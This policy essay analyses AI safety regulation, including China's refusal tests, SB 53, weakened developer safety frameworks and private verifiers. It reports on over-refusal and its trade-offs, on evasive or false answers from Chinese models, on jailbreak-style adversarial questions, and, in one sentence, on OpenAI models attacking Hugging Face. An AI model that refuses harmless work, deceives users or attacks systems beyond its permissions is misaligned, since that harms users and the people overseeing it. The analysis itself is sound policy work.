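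Chinese developers prepare thoroughly for the regulator's tests. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) quotes a report that the regulator required companies to write 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and to submit another 5,000 to 10,000 that their model would decline. 9to5Mac reported that by late 2025 specialised agencies were helping companies to pass, much as tutors prepare American students for the SAT. Such preparation can be useful, as exam practice can also teach a student the subject, but only if the model still behaves as required when users phrase things in ways the developer did not practise.

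The evidence is discouraging because models that score well on refusal tasks can do much worse on adversarial questions. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, reports that Chinese models scored 94.7% to 99.7% on tasks that called for a refusal, while American models scored 39.5% to 50.4%. But on adversarial questions, several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%, while GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude 90.2%. Liu and colleagues also found that the models that refused most were not the hardest to get around.

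Developers who train mainly on familiar questions would produce this pattern. Weaker models might also show it if they are worse at recognizing disguised questions. The Chinese scores are close to the official requirement of 95% refusals, but *ELBench* uses its own questions, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Does China's limit on refusals correct the bias?

A rule that measures only one goal can lead companies to sacrifice another. Coglianese gives the example of child-resistant medicine bottles. The first US standard tested whether children could open them, and manufacturers passed with bottles that adults also struggled to open. Frustrated adults left their aspirin bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Years later, regulators adopted a standard that also tested whether adults could open the bottles.

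China's 5% limit on refusing harmless questions serves the same purpose as the second bottle test. The Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reports that the Cyberspace Administration set the limit so that chatbots would not evade all political topics. Developers need some pressure against refusing harmless questions. *PowerBench* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones.

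Chinese models seem to have avoided this trade-off in *ELBench*, where every Chinese and American model answered nearly all the legitimate questions. Since no law limits the American models' refusals, the result doesn't show that China's limit on refusals works. The questions may have been easy to recognise as harmless.

A developer that assesses itself can also choose political questions that no sensible model would refuse, such as what year the People's Republic was founded. Questions near the boundary are much more revealing, but *CSSBench* (2026) notes that testers cannot simply translate them from English, because translations would miss indirect political references and other triggers specific to Chinese. As in the test for forbidden content, the permitted failures can all concern one subject, such as "heroic martyrs".

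The limit also applies only to refusals. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models often deflected requests written in Chinese instead of refusing them. Changing the subject may not count as a refusal, and giving a false answer, such as calling Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, does not. If developers replace refusals with evasions to meet the limit, users are arguably worse off, because they can tell from an open refusal that something is missing.

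A regulator could close much of this gap by writing its own questions, keeping them secret, and checking whether each answer is useful as well as whether the model refused. US regulators corrected their airbag test in a similar way. The test originally used only dummies the size of an average man, and airbags that passed it killed children and smaller adults in minor accidents. It now uses dummies of several sizes.

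## What do best-efforts and process duties lead developers to do?

Process duties make developers look for dangers they might otherwise ignore, and similar duties have reduced pollution and food poisoning. But regulators could measure those harms, and the catastrophic risks in AI safety frameworks are much harder to measure. In 2025 and 2026, developers added many new commitments to their frameworks while weakening many existing ones. Competition probably explains the weakening better than the new laws do.

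### Why make developers look for risks?

Before a release, usually only the developer can see the failed tests and the logs of how its staff used the model. Without a legal duty, it may have little reason to pay anyone to search them for signs of danger. If the law requires a written assessment of biological risk, the developer may hire a biologist to write it, and the biologist may ask for experiments that nobody else would have run.

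Coglianese and Crum apply similar reasoning to a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian on a dark Arizona road in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more tests at night.

Legislators also want the information for themselves, because acting without it may entrench rules that don't work, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). One aim of California's SB 53 is to produce such evidence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

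### Evidence from factories and food

In the 1990s, 14 US states required factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those covered by these laws with those that were not. The covered factories cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution. Factories reported these releases themselves, so changes in reporting could explain part of the difference.

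Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied a broader group of state programmes, which included technical advice, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting. They followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and used differences in when states adopted the programmes to estimate their effect. The programmes reduced an average factory's annual releases by 11% to 15%, but fees and penalties affected only the chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

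Food safety plans resemble AI safety frameworks more closely. Under HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), a producer identifies where contamination could occur, sets limits at those points, such as a minimum temperature, and records whether it stayed within them. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, used data from 1998 to 2008 to compare the change in juice-related illnesses with the change in a comparison group. They estimated that the US rule for juice prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year.

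That is far below the US Food and Drug Administration's forecast of at least 6,000 illnesses a year (FDA, 2001). But the two figures are hard to compare because the forecast covered all illnesses, and most food poisoning never appears in official records. For chicken, Food Safety News (2012) reported a government study's estimate that HACCP prevented about 190,000 cases of salmonella in the late 1990s. The study compared the years before and after the rule, so other changes in those years may explain some of the fall in cases.

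Both food rules combined process duties with required results. The juice rule that the FDA (1998) proposed also required producers to cut the number of bacteria by a factor of 100,000. The poultry rule also set limits on salmonella in carcasses, so under either rule a producer could keep perfect records and still fail to comply.

Bennear and Coglianese (2012), in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, concluded that several kinds of flexible rules can sometimes work to some degree, with varying results. This evidence applies best to AI harms that regulators can count, such as wrong drug doses. A factory manager can measure this year's pollution to see whether a plan to reduce it worked, but a developer cannot test a plan against bioterrorism this way, because a year without an attack is little evidence that the plan works. The incentives also differ, since a factory saves money by using less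 solvent, while a developer that discovers a danger may have to delay a product.

Planning also costs small companies more relative to their revenue. A compliance team that costs $2 million a year would take 0.4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales but 20% at one with $10 million. The FDA proposed exempting retailers that sold no more than 40,000 gallons of their own juice a year, and SB 53 requires frameworks only from developers with revenue above $500 million. But a revenue threshold also exempts a small developer with a dangerous model.

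### Paper compliance

A company can create an office, a policy and a training course without changing how it makes decisions. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this problem among US employers after Congress banned discrimination at work without specifying what compliance required. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which drew on a survey of 346 organisations, she argued that employers created equal-opportunity offices and rules partly as visible signs of compliance, and that managers could still carry on much as before.

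Judges then began to accept those signs as evidence. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that courts increasingly deferred to employers' policies and procedures, often without asking whether these worked. A court could likewise defer to a developer's 200-page safety framework without asking whether it works.

But some procedures do change results. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 US workplaces over three decades. The diversity of managers increased most broadly after workplaces made particular people responsible for progress, for example through a committee or dedicated staff. Training to reduce managers' bias did much less. AI laws may therefore do better to require a named executive with the power to stop a release than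 to require another course or policy document.

Writing a separate document for legal purposes looks at first like paper compliance, because a developer could use that document to satisfy the state and another to make decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the company wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. OpenAI likewise published a legal document alongside its older framework.

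In Anthropic's case, however, the SB 53 compliance framework covers risks that the voluntary policy dropped. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that the policy's February 2026 version removed radiological and nuclear risks, as well as references to cyber operations. Anthropic says the framework covers all of these. SB 53 may therefore have kept some risks in writing, although a document cannot show how much attention staff give them.

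### When it pays not to know

A developer has a reason to avoid a test if a bad result would force it to act. Anthropic's old policy required costly safeguards, or even a pause, once a model reached certain levels of ability. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic later acknowledged that this created an incentive not to declare that a model had reached those levels. Negligence law can add to the problem, because an internal report that a model helps with bioweapons would be valuable evidence for anyone who sued the developer.

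It is better to require safeguards until a test convincingly shows that a model doesn't need them than to require only the test, which a developer can run half-heartedly. OpenAI says it took this approach voluntarily in February 2026, when it applied its "high" cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. Under such a rule, developers would have a reason to test well, because only a convincing result would let them avoid the safeguards.

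In the dispute over the same model's misalignment safeguards, by contrast, uncertainty weighed against applying the safeguards, because OpenAI tied them to an ability it could not measure definitively. Gallagher adds that OpenAI's own safety report acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. A developer has little reason to improve its measurements if a safeguard applies only once someone proves that the model has a dangerous ability.

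Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause after a bad result and promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports go beyond system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, by assessing overall risk and explaining why the company decided to proceed. They also cover models used only inside the company if those could pose significant additional risks. Anthropic can now admit that the industry's risk is unacceptable without having to stop, so it may report risks more honestly, but its policy does less to prevent a dangerous release.

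### Vaguer promises

If a law enforces only what a developer has promised, the developer is safest making vague promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on how frameworks change, comparing successive versions from seven developers. It found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one danger level partly by a doubling in the speed of AI research. It deleted the figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The table shows the revisions in Zhu's study that were made after SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

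| Developer | Commitments weakened, removed or moved | Commitments strengthened | Commitments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Together, the six developers weakened, removed or moved 117 commitments, strengthened 45 and added 121, so the frameworks did not simply become weaker. But these totals count all commitments equally, and Anthropic's pledge to pause mattered much more than a routine promise about documentation.

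The figures don't show that SB 53 made developers vaguer. Before the law took effect, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. Anthropic also gave another reason for its changes, saying it would fall behind if it slowed down and its rivals didn't.

SB 53 did not make the changes easier to spot either. The act requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification, but not to list what changed. Zhu checked whether a reader could learn of each change, and its direction, from the developer's own account. Developers did not clearly identify 60% of changes before 2026 and 67% afterwards. They were more open about strengthening a commitment than weakening one. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision. Whether that breached SB 53 depends partly on whether the changes were "material", a term the act does not define.

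Zhu designed the coding rules and used language models for much of the coding and all of the independent checks. The checks mostly agreed on whether a commitment had become weaker but agreed less on whether the developer had announced the change, so the finding about announcements is less certain.

Zhu proposes making developers list every material change to their policies and its direction. They could largely meet this duty with a "redline", a copy of the policy with every edit marked. Anthropic published redlines for five of the seven revisions of its policy that Zhu counted, but not for the largest. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions issued between February and July 2026, so an auditor also has to work out which promises applied on the day of a release.

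Williams and Freund defend some of the loosening. Anthropic's old pledge let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, and Williams and Freund already doubted that it would ever pause. They think it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain promises that nobody will follow. SB 53 also gives developers a reason to drop such promises, because they can now be fined for breaking one in their framework. A shorter framework might therefore be more truthful, but the public loses the pressure that even an unreliable promise put on the company.

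### Settling for the industry norm

When courts judge care by common practice, a developer gains little legal protection from doing more than its rivals. If every developer tests with 100 participants, the first to test with 550 pays more and may find a problem that delays its product.

Anthropic's 2026 policy openly makes some of its safeguards depend on what competitors do. It now recommends protection against theft by the most capable governments for the whole industry, but does not commit Anthropic to providing it alone. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Williams and Freund fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

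Common practice can also improve. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. One company's careful work can help regulators too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that if one developer hires outside auditors or publishes detailed thresholds, others will find it harder to call such measures impractical.

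Regulators can use this evidence only if the legal standard can require more than the average company does. The EU Code's "state of the art" standard can, and so can the standard applied by American courts that don't treat industry custom as conclusive. Even then, regulators may have no better example to cite if no company invests in a better biological trial.

### Private verifiers and California's SB 813

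One way to repair process duties is to have outsiders judge them by their results. *Regulatory Markets*, by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, proposes that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators. Governments would audit the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

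The government might allow medical chatbots to recommend a dangerous dose in one of every million answers. One private regulator could require a dose-checking program, while another might continuously sample conversations. Developers would choose between the regulators, rewarding whichever found the cheaper way to reach the target. Hadfield and Clark argue that this would bring private expertise into regulation while letting elected governments decide how much risk is acceptable.

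The scheme works only if the government can measure the outcome. The government can count wrong doses in a sample, but disasters are too rare to show which regulators are good. If ten developers went ten years without a disaster, the rule of three would show only that the annual risk for each was below about 3%, even assuming that risk was constant. For catastrophic risks, the government would have to judge regulators by their methods, and would again face the problem of assessing care.

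State Senator Jerry McNerney adapted the idea in California's SB 813, which he introduced in 2025. The bill's early text allowed the attorney general to designate private organisations that would certify AI models. Certification would strengthen a developer's defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. But each organisation would propose its own plan for keeping risks acceptable, so the state would approve a plan instead of setting the outcome.

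Critics of such schemes object that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. A strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one, especially if both sold the same protection against lawsuits. This happens in other industries. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59%.

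For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. A legislature could copy much of this by charging developers a fee and letting a public agency assign the verifiers. However, random assignment would remove the competition for customers that Hadfield and Clark rely on. The few experts able to test the most advanced models might also have worked for several of the developers.

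### Safe harbours and skipped steps

A safe harbour encourages developers to take the steps it lists, because they know in advance what will protect them. But it can also encourage them to stop there. If it guarantees immunity to any developer that completes a standard biological trial, a developer that suspects the trial misses something has no legal reason to investigate. A strong safe harbour would also require judges to trust paperwork that, as Edelman's research suggests, they already tend to trust too much.

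A presumption of care that victims can rebut is safer than immunity. Legislators could also make the protection expire unless the standard is updated, and deny it to any developer that hid a bad result. The US Environmental Protection Agency offers a useful model for discouraging developers from avoiding tests. It reduces or waives part of the penalty for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them, but it can still recover the money they saved by breaking the rules.

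The law can also increase liability for developers that skip a required step. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a dangerous ability, which would require $50 million of safeguards. Testing and any necessary safeguards would cost the developer $11 million on average. Without the safeguards, a dangerous model would have a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, so skipping the test would create $20 million of expected harm.

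If victims can prove carelessness in only one case in four, the developer expects to pay $5 million for skipping the test, so it doesn't run the test. If the law presumes carelessness when a developer skips the test, and victims then win three cases in four, the expected payment rises to $15 million and testing becomes the cheaper choice. The developer should be able to rebut the presumption by showing that the test would not have revealed the danger. Otherwise, it could owe as much for a missing form as for a skipped test. The rule also has little effect on a company that could never pay $1 billion.

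### Turning incidents into standards

Incident reports can improve a process duty if regulators use them to change what developers must do. The juice rule followed several outbreaks, including one in 1999 that caused 423 illnesses across 20 US states and three Canadian provinces. Minor and Parrett then used records of later illnesses to estimate whether the rule had worked.

An AI regulator would also need reports of near misses, because its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe before people die. One of the most informative incidents of 2026 was the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover, as Pho reported. Developers may also define incidents narrowly or avoid looking for them, for the same reasons that they avoid tests. Coglianese and Crum point to aviation, where people can anonymously report dangerous behaviour by pilots, and suggest a central, compulsory reporting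 system for AI.

Someone also needs the power to act on the reports. New York's new office can write further rules, but California's law gives its agency no similar power, according to Cooley. California's legislature must therefore pass a new statute to turn most lessons from the reports into duties. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development and better manage its risks.
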